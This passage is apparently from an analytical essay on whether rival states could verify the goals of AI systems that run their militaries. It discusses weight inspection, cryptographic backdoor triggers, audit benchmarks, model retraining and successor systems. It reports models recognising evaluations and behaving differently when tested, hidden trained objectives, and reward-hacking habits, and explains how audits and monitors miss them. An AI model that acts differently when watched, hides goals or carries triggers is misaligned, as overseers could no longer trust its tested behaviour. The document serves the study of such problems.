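The comparison with the worm is imperfect, because a map of neurons leaves out much of how strongly each connection acts, whereas a file of weights contains everything needed to run the network. B could therefore test a system it did not understand, but it could not explain the results or find dispositions that the tests did not trigger. Finnveden and colleagues expect progress here, because once AI systems match human experts, many copies could each study a small part of a network. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build highly transparent systems. According to the forum essay, AI systems that gain from being trusted would also have a reason to rebuild themselves in a more readable form, though the first advanced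 systems would probably be worse at proving their intentions than later ones. If so, the danger to A and B would be greatest in the early years.

Some inputs cannot be tested because testers have no practical way to produce them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the product. A's engineers could choose two such primes, store only the product in the system, and make the system drop its restraint whenever a message contains both primes. One of A's generals could then set off the change with a single message, while B's testers could not find the primes and so could not trigger it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a disloyal system itself waits for an input that its testers could not have made. They suggest supervising the system whenever such an input arrives, or reading its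 internals. A foreign inspector would not be there to supervise, so B would have to rely on reading the internals.

A also has a strong reason to refuse. With a copy of the system that runs A's defences, B could rehearse an attack on it thousands of times and keep the version that worked. It would learn, for example, that silent radars trigger a launch, and could use this to make A look like the aggressor. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff: the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. The paper proposes, among other things, a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing either side's secrets. A could load its system there, B could run its tests, and only the results would leave the building. This would make inspection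 more acceptable to A, though a long list of test results could still help an attacker.

### Systems that B never sees

An inspection covers only the system that A presents. A might show B a peaceful system while another one plans military operations. Or it might show B the system that does the planning but leave the missiles connected to something else. The forum essay mentions a related trick, in which an agent secretly changes something in its surroundings before it makes itself readable. For example, A's government could set up an automatic launcher before inviting the inspectors.

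The ease of copying that helps B's testers also helps A hide systems. The weights of a large model fit on a few disks, so they are easier to hide than a missile launcher, which is several metres long and needs a road. A could copy the inspected system overnight, train the copy to behave differently and run it anywhere with enough computer chips.

Harack and colleagues conclude that checks made without a state's cooperation are of limited use, because they cannot reliably show in detail what computations the state is running. Satellites can find large data centres and the power lines that feed them, but cannot show what the machines inside are doing. The researchers judge that states could not verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort on special hardware. For AI-enabled weapons, which B cares about most, they rate verification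 as very limited now and still only limited after those five years, partly because the devices move around and partly because armies will not let foreigners inspect them.

Better reading does little to solve the problem of hidden systems. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is running a hostile system, and that A would hide such a system half the time. Out of 100 such cases, A would have a hostile system in ten and hide it in five. Even if B's reading never makes a mistake, it catches only the other five. Of the 95 cases that pass, five are hostile, so the risk falls from 10% to just over 5%. If A knows how good the reading is, it will hide a hostile system every time, and B learns nothing from a clean result. B would need to find every system that matters, or at least trace which systems control A's missiles, before the reading was much use.

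### What auditors can find today

Researchers test goal-reading by planting a goal or behaviour in a model and checking whether an auditor can find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 versions of an openly available model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to confess it. One of the behaviours, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what B would worry about. The auditor was an AI agent that questioned the model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

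The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine the model's internal computations did worse than this, which is discouraging for anyone who expects transparency to make up for the limits of testing. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the versions that were hardest to audit. B's inspectors would have a harder job than the auditor, who knew that every model was hiding something. The benchmark contains no innocent models, so it cannot measure how often an auditor would make false accusations.

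In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that leads any variant to report its own behaviour. With the add-on, the AuditBench auditor succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool they tested. They also applied it to a model that had learned to exploit a flawed automatic grader through 52 separate habits. The add-on revealed 16 of the habits but never the objective behind them, so it would have given B a list of odd things that A's system does without the reason for them. It also worked much less well on behaviours already present in the model from which the variants came, which models reported in 8 to 10% of answers instead of 22 to 26%. B would rarely have an innocent earlier version of A's system for comparison.

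Other tools describe a model's internal state in sentences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a trial in which another model had to tell true descriptions from false ones. It always chose the true description over one of a different internal state. When the false description was fluent and differed from the true one in only a few claims, it chose correctly 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One wrong word in such a description, for example about who counts as an attacker, could mislead an inspector.

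Developers report that their models recognise tests more often with each generation. Infobae summarises a comparison, published by OpenAI in late 2026, of six models in a safety test and in similar real work. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did better in real work than in the test. Many had guessed wrongly what the test was for, and the ones that did performed much worse. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. Within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American ones, according to Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

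Under Anthropic's published principles, its Claude models should behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's checks of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts contained internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this influence a choice, against 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. A small outside experiment suggests the effect could be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference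 to the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it rests on a single task. Still, inspection by a rival would resemble that extra line, since A's system would have every clue that someone was examining it.

If these methods improve enough, B could reliably read the dispositions of the systems that run A's policy, including any systems A would have preferred to hide. B would then know what goals those systems pursue when nobody is giving them orders, and which orders they would accept. B would still have to find out who gives the orders and what those people want.

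## The people the AI answers to

B's experts could have a copy of the system that runs A's missiles, know that A has no other, and use tools that never err. If they found that the system's only goal was to do what A's president tells it, B's government would still know hardly more about A's plans than it did before. The president could order an attack tomorrow, and the system would carry it out.

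The finding lets B stop worrying that the system will start a war by itself or slip out of its officers' control. But B can no longer hope that soldiers will balk at an order, or that leaders will never give the order because they expect soldiers to balk. In August 1991 the officials who tried to overthrow Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers held back, where an obedient machine would have gone in, and the coup collapsed within days.

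### Control against readability

A's government could choose a less obedient system. The table lists some goals it might give the system that runs its missiles and what would follow if B verified each one.

| Verified goal | What B learns | What A's president can still order |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president | who commands the missiles | anything |
| Obey orders that the president and parliament have both approved | an attack needs a vote, which B might notice | anything parliament will approve |
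| Obey the president, but never fire first | these missiles will not open a war | anything except a first launch |
| Defend A's territory and take orders from nobody | what the missiles will do in most crises | nothing, short of replacing the system |

Further down the table, B knows more and the president has less freedom. The two must change together, because B can predict A's conduct from the system's weights only to the extent that the weights, rather than people, determine that conduct. A government that wants its rival to read its intentions this way therefore has to give up control.

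Some goals require a president to give up more than others, though. A president who never meant to fire first gives up little by accepting the third goal, and B learns something it badly wants to know. The fourth goal requires giving up far more, because if training has left a fault in the system, such as launching when B's radars go silent, no one in A can overrule it.

Governments also have their own reasons to prefer obedient systems. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues compare two ways for an institution to check that its many AI systems remain loyal. In the first, the checkers learn the institution's goal and check whether each system still has it. In the second, one central source interprets the goal, and the checkers check only whether each system is trying to do what that source wants. Alignment researchers call a system that tries to do what the source wants *intent-aligned*.

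Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that an institution with a very complex goal would favour a central source of guidance for its AI systems. A foreign ministry, for example, may want to hold the border, protect trade, avoid embarrassing an ally and leave room for a deal after the next election, and nobody could write all this down with the right weights. With a central source, a checker only has to check whether a system correctly predicts what the source would say, which can be settled by asking the source, and whether the system is motivated to act on its prediction. An intent-aligned system will also ask for guidance in a strange situation, whereas a system that merely shares most of the ministry's goals might act without asking. If every system kept its own version of the goal, the versions could drift apart until the systems came into conflict. The main drawback is that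 everything depends on one source, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements first.

This makes sense for A but is bad for B. The systems A can most easily keep loyal are those whose goals point back to the government, and B's inspectors can trace that loyalty only as far as A's ministers. They could trace it further if the central source were itself an AI. Finnveden and colleagues also consider this case, in which an institution stores a system and starts it afresh whenever it needs a judgement on a hard case. B could read that system, but A's ministers would then have accepted a judge they could not overrule, as in the fourth row of the table.

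### Binding oneself through an agent

Game theorists have studied a similar problem with human agents since the 1950s. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows this, he has no reason to believe the buyer's refusal to go higher. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

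An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. A company's directors might authorise an agent to pay up to $16,000, and then not meet again for months. Schelling insisted that the seller must be able to see and understand the restriction, since otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility for nothing. He also described agents who have incentives of their own. A motorist might not bother to sue over a dented car, but his insurance company will, because it has to protect its reputation for future cases.

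Schelling's buyer binds himself to pressure the other side, but a state could bind itself to reassure it. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when everybody knows the agents' contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one from which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, can become the only equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player would do better by changing only their own. The paper used a strict version, in which players cannot rely on threats or promises that they would not carry out.

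A small game shows why "everybody knows" matters so much. This time B is the state whose intentions are in doubt. A moves first and either stays armed or trusts B and disarms. If A disarms, B chooses whether to exploit A's weakness.

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stays armed | 0 | 0 |
| A disarms and B refrains | 3 | 3 |
| A disarms and B exploits | −5 | 5 |

Without AI, A decides by predicting what B would do. If A disarms, B gets 5 by exploiting and 3 by refraining, so B will exploit and A will lose 5. A therefore stays armed and both get nothing, although both would get 3 if A disarmed and B refrained.

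Now B hands its choice to an AI system that is publicly bound to refrain, and A verifies this. A disarms, the system refrains, and each side gets 3. B does better because it can no longer take the 5.

In the other version, B's system does whatever B's government tells it, and A cannot see the instructions. A's inspectors confirm beyond doubt that the system is obedient. If there is any chance that A will disarm, B's best secret instruction is to exploit, because that gives B 5 instead of 3. A can work this out, so it stays armed and both sides get 0, the same result as if B had no AI.

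Katz (1991) proved in *Game-Playing Agents* that if outsiders cannot see the agents' contracts, hiring agents leaves the equilibrium outcomes of a game unchanged under two conditions. Everybody must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and principal and agent must have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz thought that these conditions would typically fail. Real agents are lazy or afraid of risk, so their employers write clauses to motivate or protect them, and as a side effect those clauses may bind the agent in dealings with others.

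An obedient AI system comes much closer to Katz's conditions than any human agent does. It needs no bonus and has no career to protect. An ambassador who would resign rather than deliver an ultimatum gives the other side some protection, and replacing him with an intent-aligned system would remove that protection.

### Hidden instructions that still work

Other economists have found cases where hidden contracts do work as commitments. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) call the sceptics' intuition convincing but say the formal analysis is not obvious. The disagreement matters here because B might hope to reassure A without letting anyone inspect its instructions.

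*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives the clearest example. A proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 of a $6 total and keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder playing for himself would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder can hire an agent to answer for him and pay her only if she rejects $1 or accepts $5. A proposer who could read this contract would offer $5.

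In Koçkesen and Ok's version, the proposer can see that the responder has hired an agent but cannot see the agent's contract. He might still ask why a responder would pay an agent to accept $1 when the responder could have accepted it himself for nothing. If the proposer thinks a tough contract is at least 80% likely, his best choice is the generous offer. So hiring an agent can by itself change the outcome, provided that the proposer takes the hiring as deliberate and the responder cannot easily rewrite the contract afterwards.

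By this reasoning, a state can use an agent with secret orders to look tough, but will find it hard to use one to look restrained. The tough agent never has to reject anything, because the other side makes a generous offer and her employer wants her to accept it. In the disarmament game, B's system would have to refrain from exploiting A just when doing so would benefit B most. If A sees that B has gone to the expense of appointing an AI, A can conclude only that B expects A to disarm, because B would have been just as willing to pay for the system if it meant to exploit A.

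Partial visibility helps more. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that the benefits of an unobserved agent depend on the chance that outsiders will observe the arrangement after all, on whether the game is repeated, and on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions. To illustrate the first factor with the disarmament game, suppose A has a 50% chance of seeing B's order before it decides, and B cannot change the order afterwards. If B orders exploitation, half the time A sees the order and stays armed, leaving B with 0, and half the time B gets 5, so B averages 2.5. If B orders restraint, it gets 3. B therefore orders restraint, and A can disarm even when it has not seen the order. The arrangement works whenever A's chance of seeing the order is above 40%.

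Repetition helps for a similar reason. A state that cheats once gains 2, then loses 3 in every later round in which its rival distrusts it. But a successful attack may leave the rival unable to play another round, so repetition is a weaker deterrent against the attacks by B that A fears most.

The assumption that B cannot change its order is the weak point. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that principals announce in public but can always renegotiate in secret. Some of these announcements still commit the principal, depending on how each agent's best action responds to the other's and on how directly the rival's actions affect the principal. So a published rule may commit a government even if the government could secretly change it. In the disarmament game, however, B gains by exploiting A whatever B has announced.

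### Systems that refuse their own government

B's best move in that game was to use a system that would disobey B. Several proposals would build something like this into real AI systems. In 2025, Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed *treaty-following AI*, systems that follow their principals' instructions except those that would break a particular treaty. Patell and Guest compare the idea to writing sovereignty into a model specification. They note that the United States has already pledged, in the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China, to respect other countries' sovereignty. A specification could apply the same pledge to the AI systems that do the government's work.

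They think such a clause would be a useful signal even if American officials could get around it fairly easily. The government could make the clause harder to remove by requiring an audit whenever someone strips it from a model, letting very few people use the stripped version, and changing the specification only through a public process. These rules would make breaking the pledge a little harder and more embarrassing.

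A much stronger version is what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action taken now that makes some later action very difficult or impossible. They are concerned with an extreme case in which AI puts the United States so far ahead that it could threaten its rivals' survival. A guarantee could cover capabilities, by building systems that cannot, for example, design revolutionary weapons, or propensities, by building systems that could design them but refuse, even when their operators ask. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and that users often find ways around refusals.

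Useful knowledge is also hard to restrict to peaceful uses. A system might refuse to plan an invasion and still help engineers design a denser battery, which would give attack drones a longer range. To prevent this, the system would have to refuse to help with much ordinary science, and few governments would accept that.

A treaty clause has the advantage that both sides have already agreed on its text. If B's inspectors tried to check directly that A's system would never harm B, the two governments would disagree about what counts as harm. But treaties have exceptions, and somebody has to decide when they apply. The UN Charter allows self-defence, including the defence of others. The US government partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as helping another nation to defend itself, and Patell and Guest point out that a government could justify far more drastic uses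 of AI in the same way. An AI system that faithfully followed the Charter as its own government's lawyers interpret it might refuse very little.

### Refusal as a missing capability

Now suppose A's 200 missiles are under a system that verifiably refuses to fire first, while human crews control another 60. B has learned something closer to a fact about A's weapons than about A's intentions. If A's president decides to attack, he has 60 missiles for the opening strike instead of 260, but his plans are as hidden as before. B can treat the 200 much as it would treat missiles without fuel, and Mearsheimer could accept all of this without changing his theory.

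The refusal doesn't even reliably limit how A can use its weapons. The president could start a war with the 60 crewed missiles. B would fire back, the system would detect an attack on A, and the other 200 missiles would become available. A rule against firing first constrains a government only if the system also takes account of who started the fighting.

Installing the refusal might itself be evidence of peaceful intentions, but only if a government with aggressive plans would not have installed it. Patell and Guest make this point about costs that a state pays up front whatever it does later. An aggressive state will pay such costs too, because it has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid a preventive attack while it is still preparing. Likewise, an aggressor would install a refusal that it could easily undo, for instance by retraining the system, so B learns little from seeing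 one installed. If the government cannot undo the refusal, B can rely on it whatever the government wants. B learns much about motives from the choice to install it only when removing the refusal is possible but slow or embarrassing.

Arms designers have a version of this idea that does not depend on an AI system's goodwill. Patell and Guest discuss *active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987 as weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. An ideal active shield could fire only in response to an attack. They cite permissive action links, the coded locks that stop people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation, as a partial precedent. But those locks restrain an individual officer, not the armed forces as a whole. They strengthen a government's control over its weapons, while a rival would want that control limited.

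### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Events in 2026 gave some indication of how a government reacts when someone else sets limits on its AI. In 2025 the US Defense Department had made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Patell and Guest cite these awards as evidence of the military's interest. Early in 2026 the Department asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged this in court.

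The Department said that it had no interest in doing either of the forbidden things, but it objected to a supplier deciding the matter. OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the Department at about the same time, said that its contract contained similar limits, so the dispute seems to have been at least as much about who decides as about what the models could do. If the Department was telling the truth, a government with no plan to do something may still fight hard to keep the option. B should therefore not treat a refusal to accept limits as proof of a hostile plan. B also should not expect governments to accept a foreclosure guarantee readily, although one dispute with one administration is weak evidence about other countries or later years.

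Schelling warned that the seller of the house could undo this kind of arrangement by offering the person who had taken the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it. A commitment that rests on a third party lasts only while nobody can get that party to negotiate. If an AI company has its offices, staff and largest customers in one country, that country's government can easily get it to negotiate. Anthropic held out, but the government could buy from another company.

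Developers also treat government systems differently from public ones. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies in June 2025, it said they refuse less often when working with classified material. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says that the document covers its general-access models and that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The different treatment is sensible, since an intelligence analyst has to work with documents that a public chatbot should avoid. But it means that a rival state can't assume the published rules, or its own tests of the public model, accurately describe the related system that the government uses.

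### Whose plan counts as the state's

The goal "obey the government" is unclear as well as uninformative, because a government consists of people who disagree. In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a section of railway near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers, and began to occupy Manchuria. The cabinet in Tokyo had not approved the operation and tried to limit it. A foreign spy who accurately reported the cabinet's intentions would have misled his own government about what Japan was going to do.

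Verified obedience would help with this kind of uncertainty. If the Kwantung Army had consisted of systems that took orders only from the cabinet, its officers could not have conquered territory without the cabinet's approval. Verified obedience would also partly answer Irfan's objection to Rosato about combining leaders' intentions, since the system's goal would show whose orders count and what happens when they conflict.

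In the United States, it could matter a great deal whom a military AI answers to. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited strikes without asking it. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. Officials have argued that some operations, such as the 2011 intervention in Libya, do not count as "hostilities" under the resolution. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by giving Congress a firmer role in any decision to strike first. A military AI that verifiably refused to start a war without a vote of Congress would reassure them further, because foreign governments could follow the debate.

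The wording would need care. One bill that Patell and Guest examine, from 2014, covers combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. It might not cover an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert action is harder still, since the president can limit notice of it to eight members of Congress.

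Even perfect knowledge of every leader's mind may not reveal what the state will do. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse groups whose collective judgements differ from those of their members. A's war cabinet could face this problem. Its three members agree that A should strike first only if B is about to attack and a first strike would succeed.

| | Is B about to attack? | Would a first strike succeed? | Strike first? |
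|---|---|---|---|
| President | yes | yes | yes |
| Defence minister | yes | no | no |
| Foreign minister | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the cabinet votes directly on whether to strike, it decides against it. If it votes on each question of fact and lets an AI system draw the conclusion, the decision is to strike, although two of the three members are against it. Even if B knew what all three members thought, it could not predict A's decision without also knowing the procedure, which it could learn by inspecting the AI. List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that are not a simple sum of its members'. Even an obedient system can therefore be useful for B to inspect, as a record of how A turns disagreement into orders.

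### Reading the leaders instead

B could also use its own AI to infer what A's leaders are planning. Pruet and colleagues distinguish technological secrets, which concern the physical world, from *social secrets*, which concern people, such as a cabinet's discussions of its war plans. A social secret is safe only while it is guarded and nobody can predict what the people who know it will do. Statistical methods already support surprisingly strong inferences about human behaviour, and Pruet and colleagues write that some AI models forecast world events about as accurately as experts do. They suggest that, in the extreme case, AI might reconstruct roughly what ministers said in private without a spy or a leak.

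If so, B would not need A's cooperation, and this would challenge realism more directly than any reading of an obedient machine. It would weaken Rosato's access argument at its strongest point. A model could weigh together thousands of small traces, such as cancelled leave, unusual travel and changes in what officials say. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, worried that enemies could do this to American forces because they operate in patterns.

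B's experts can test a copy of A's missile system directly, but if they build a model of A's president from his speeches and habits, they are testing only their own guess about him. He may be tired or newly frightened, or have heard something that morning that isn't in the model. He can also use AI to find out which of his habits reveal his intentions and to stage misleading ones. Pruet and colleagues think AI could expose secrets but also make a rival's secrets harder to understand, since much of the important work may happen inside a small data centre that outsiders cannot observe.

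Leaders who use AI also create a record that they did not leave before. A president who talks through his options with an AI adviser, or types orders for an AI system to carry out, puts his reasoning into text. A spy who stole a year of those conversations would know more about his plans than one who sat in on a few meetings. But leaders with something to hide would probably avoid discussing it with a system whose logs might leak. During the Suez crisis, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, was dismayed to learn that the secret agreement with France and Israel had been written down, and he tried to have the copies destroyed.

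Knowing a rival's intentions could also be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues warn that a better understanding of a rival can encourage adventurism by making a government confident of winning. If B's models showed that A's president would back down in a crisis, B might start one because it knew his intentions.

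## Retraining and replacing the AI

B's experts may have read the goal of the system that runs A's missiles, and B may know who commands the system and which orders it would refuse. But A's engineers can change the system's weights after the inspection and give it a different goal. Reading the weights therefore doesn't solve Rosato's problem of future intentions as long as A can change them, even though they hold the disposition behind the AI's later plans.

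### What would have to stay the same

B's findings would stay true only if A left its system's weights and instructions unchanged and did not replace the system.

| What must stay fixed | How A could change it | What B would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | train the system further, or edit the numbers directly | that the running file is the one B's experts tested |
| Instructions | rewrite the standing orders that the system reads before every task | that the text in use matches the text in the tests |
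| Successors | put a new system in charge, perhaps one that the old system helped to build | that A has no untested replacement ready |

Changes to an AI's instructions are easy to overlook. A system that will never fire first still relies on information about whether B has attacked. If an officer added the false sentence "B's forces crossed the border at dawn" to its standing orders, it might launch even though its weights had not changed.

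Software makes some of this checking easier. A *hash* is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file, and a change to even one weight will almost certainly produce a different number. B could record the model's hash at the inspection and later check only whether the running system has the same one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out a scheme of this kind for a civilian agency. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software. When the program starts, the processor measures what it has loaded and signs a report, and an outside verifier compares the report with the published list. The verifier never sees the model, so A would not have to hand over a copy.

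*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a related check that blocks an AI agent if its model, tools or standing instructions differ from the approved versions. The check was tested only in a simulation and did not examine the machine running the agent.

Such reports have two weaknesses for B. The processor's signature depends on a key that the chip's manufacturer controls, so B would have to trust a company that A's government might be able to pressure. And a matching fingerprint shows only that a file has not changed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot reproduce a trained model to check its maker's claims about it, because training involves chance. If A's engineers had hidden a secret trigger in the system before B's visit, the fingerprint would still match.

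### When a state's aims change

Patell and Guest call the human side of this problem *type shift*. In game theory, a state's "type" is the characteristics that others cannot observe, in this case how much it would want to use an overwhelming advantage against its rivals. In standard signalling models, type is fixed, so once B has good evidence that A is restrained, B can stay reassured.

Real governments are less constant, since both their members and their members' aims change. Patell and Guest add that B may expect A's leaders to become more aggressive as dominance becomes achievable. Nobody in A's government has held that much power, so their past behavior is a poor guide to how they would use it.

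A simple model shows how much damage this can do. B must choose between waiting and a preventive war, in which it would lose *c*. If B waits and A then turns aggressive, B loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. If the chance of A turning is *p*, B's expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so B holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c/V*. If B would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 in a later defeat, it can tolerate a 10% chance that A turns. A 2% chance each year adds up to 9.6% over five years and 11.4% over six. B would therefore wait if the danger lasted five years and attack if it lasted six, although it knows in both cases that A is restrained today. The model is crude because it assumes that an aggressive A would use its advantage, but it shows how B could be right about A's present intentions and still go to war.

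An AI system that made A's decisions would avoid both causes of type shift as long as A did not retrain or replace it. It would not lose an election or retire, and it would not necessarily become more ambitious as A grew stronger. B could check this by simulating crises in which A has overwhelming force. But the people who own the system would still change, and a new president could order the engineers to alter it, so B would still have to predict what the people in A's next government would do.

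Patell and Guest suggest that continuous diplomacy can help, because each meeting gives some fresh evidence that a state's aims have not shifted. Repeated inspections would give better evidence, but B could not learn from either about a change that A will make next month.

### Undoing a refusal

A new government in A could remove an unwelcome restraint without building a new system. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that whoever holds a model's weights can undo its trained refusals at little cost. The framework deals mainly with malicious users of models that anyone can download, but a government that holds its own model's weights is in at least as strong a position. The framework also warns that the usual ways of evaluating safeguards can make them look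 more durable than they are.

Patell and Guest conclude that state A would have to show both that its model had a certain restraint when state B inspected it and that nobody had altered the model since.

A could also weaken the restraint by accident. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless, widely used data can erode a model's safety training. If A's engineers taught the system to recognise a new type of radar, they might also weaken its rule against firing first. B therefore could not treat every change in behaviour as a betrayal. Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again whenever they materially change a model's training data, training methods, architecture or tools. A military system would need such changes constantly. If A refused every update to keep B's inspection valid, its system might eventually mistake a new type of airliner from B for a bomber.

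Retraining a model to drop its refusals is easier than teaching it knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues rate filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training data as one of the most durable defences, because models trained this way resist later tampering much better. Filtering could help with a system that should know nothing about making pathogens, but it is little use for one that controls missiles, which needs the same knowledge to retaliate as to strike first.

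### A restrained system that builds an unrestrained one

Even if A could not alter the inspected system, it could use that system to make another. AI models already help to develop their successors, so a system that would never take part in an attack might still help to train one that would. Patell and Guest call this the *succession problem*.

An engineer in A could use the restrained system to help train a new controller that does what the old system would refuse to do. The engineer could ask it to write a million simulated border crises, and later to clean up a scoring program. Both requests look like ordinary work, and neither requires the system to fire a weapon. The engineer sets the scores so that the new controller earns most of its points by destroying airfields early.

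A guarantee could in principle pass from one generation to the next. Each system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor had the same guarantee, including this refusal. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely hard, since developers cannot yet steer even one generation reliably. The risk of failure would also accumulate. If each handover preserved the guarantee 95% of the time, it would survive ten handovers about 60% of the time, and ten handovers might take only five years.

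The guarantee would also cover only help from the old system. A's engineers built that system without its help and could build another the same way, more slowly. Patell and Guest see some value in the delay. They also discuss, as a much more speculative idea, devices that would lock or destroy some of a state's key assets if it broke its commitments. Building an unrestrained system might count as a breach, but the devices would still need some way to detect it.

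### Why AI goals could be steadier than human ones

In the cases so far, somebody in A wanted to change the system or was careless with it. If A instead wanted to keep its system's goal, it would have means of doing so that no human government has. *AGI and Lock-in* lists what usually changes people's goals: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people probably react to these things because it helped their ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could build an AI without many of these reactions.

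Finnveden and colleagues also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. An AI system does not age, and if A stored copies in many places, no accident or assassination could remove it.

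Copying doesn't have to introduce mistakes either. If a computer keeps several copies of a file and uses the majority value wherever they differ, the chance of an undetected error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that a stored goal could survive for millions of years without a copying error. A written constitution can also last a long time, but the judges who interpret it are replaced every few decades.

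These methods protect the stored file and the calculations, but they cannot stop a system from changing as it learns. A system that guards a border for years has to learn new facts, and its goals may be mixed up with its knowledge, as people's seem to be. The meaning of a word in its goal might also shift. If it learned about cyber operations, it might begin to count a virus in A's radar network as an attack.

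Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could reset its systems often to a thoroughly tested state, and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that have to run for longer. It could also put each decision to several copies with slightly different histories and follow the majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of drifting, two or more would drift together only about three times in 10,000. Voting helps much less if the same argument would persuade every copy, and Finnveden and colleagues say that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

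Frequent resets would also help B, because a system that returned to its inspected state every night would start each morning as the same system that B had tested.

But with the phrase "that it wanted to", Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is trying to preserve its own goals, whereas B is worried about a government that may decide to abandon them. An AI's goal could be much less likely than a president's to change by accident, but it could be easier for the government to change deliberately, because a government can't retrain its president.

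Two rivals might deal with this by sharing control. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) mentions proposals in which each party to a treaty holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt their work by withholding those keys. Similarly, A's missile controller might accept new weights only if both A and B approved them.

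### The price of a system nobody can correct

Shared control would make faults awkward to fix. If A's engineers found the fault that makes its system launch when B's radars go silent, A would need B's permission to repair its own defences, and asking would reveal to B how to set off A's missiles. If nobody could change the system, both countries would have to live with the fault.

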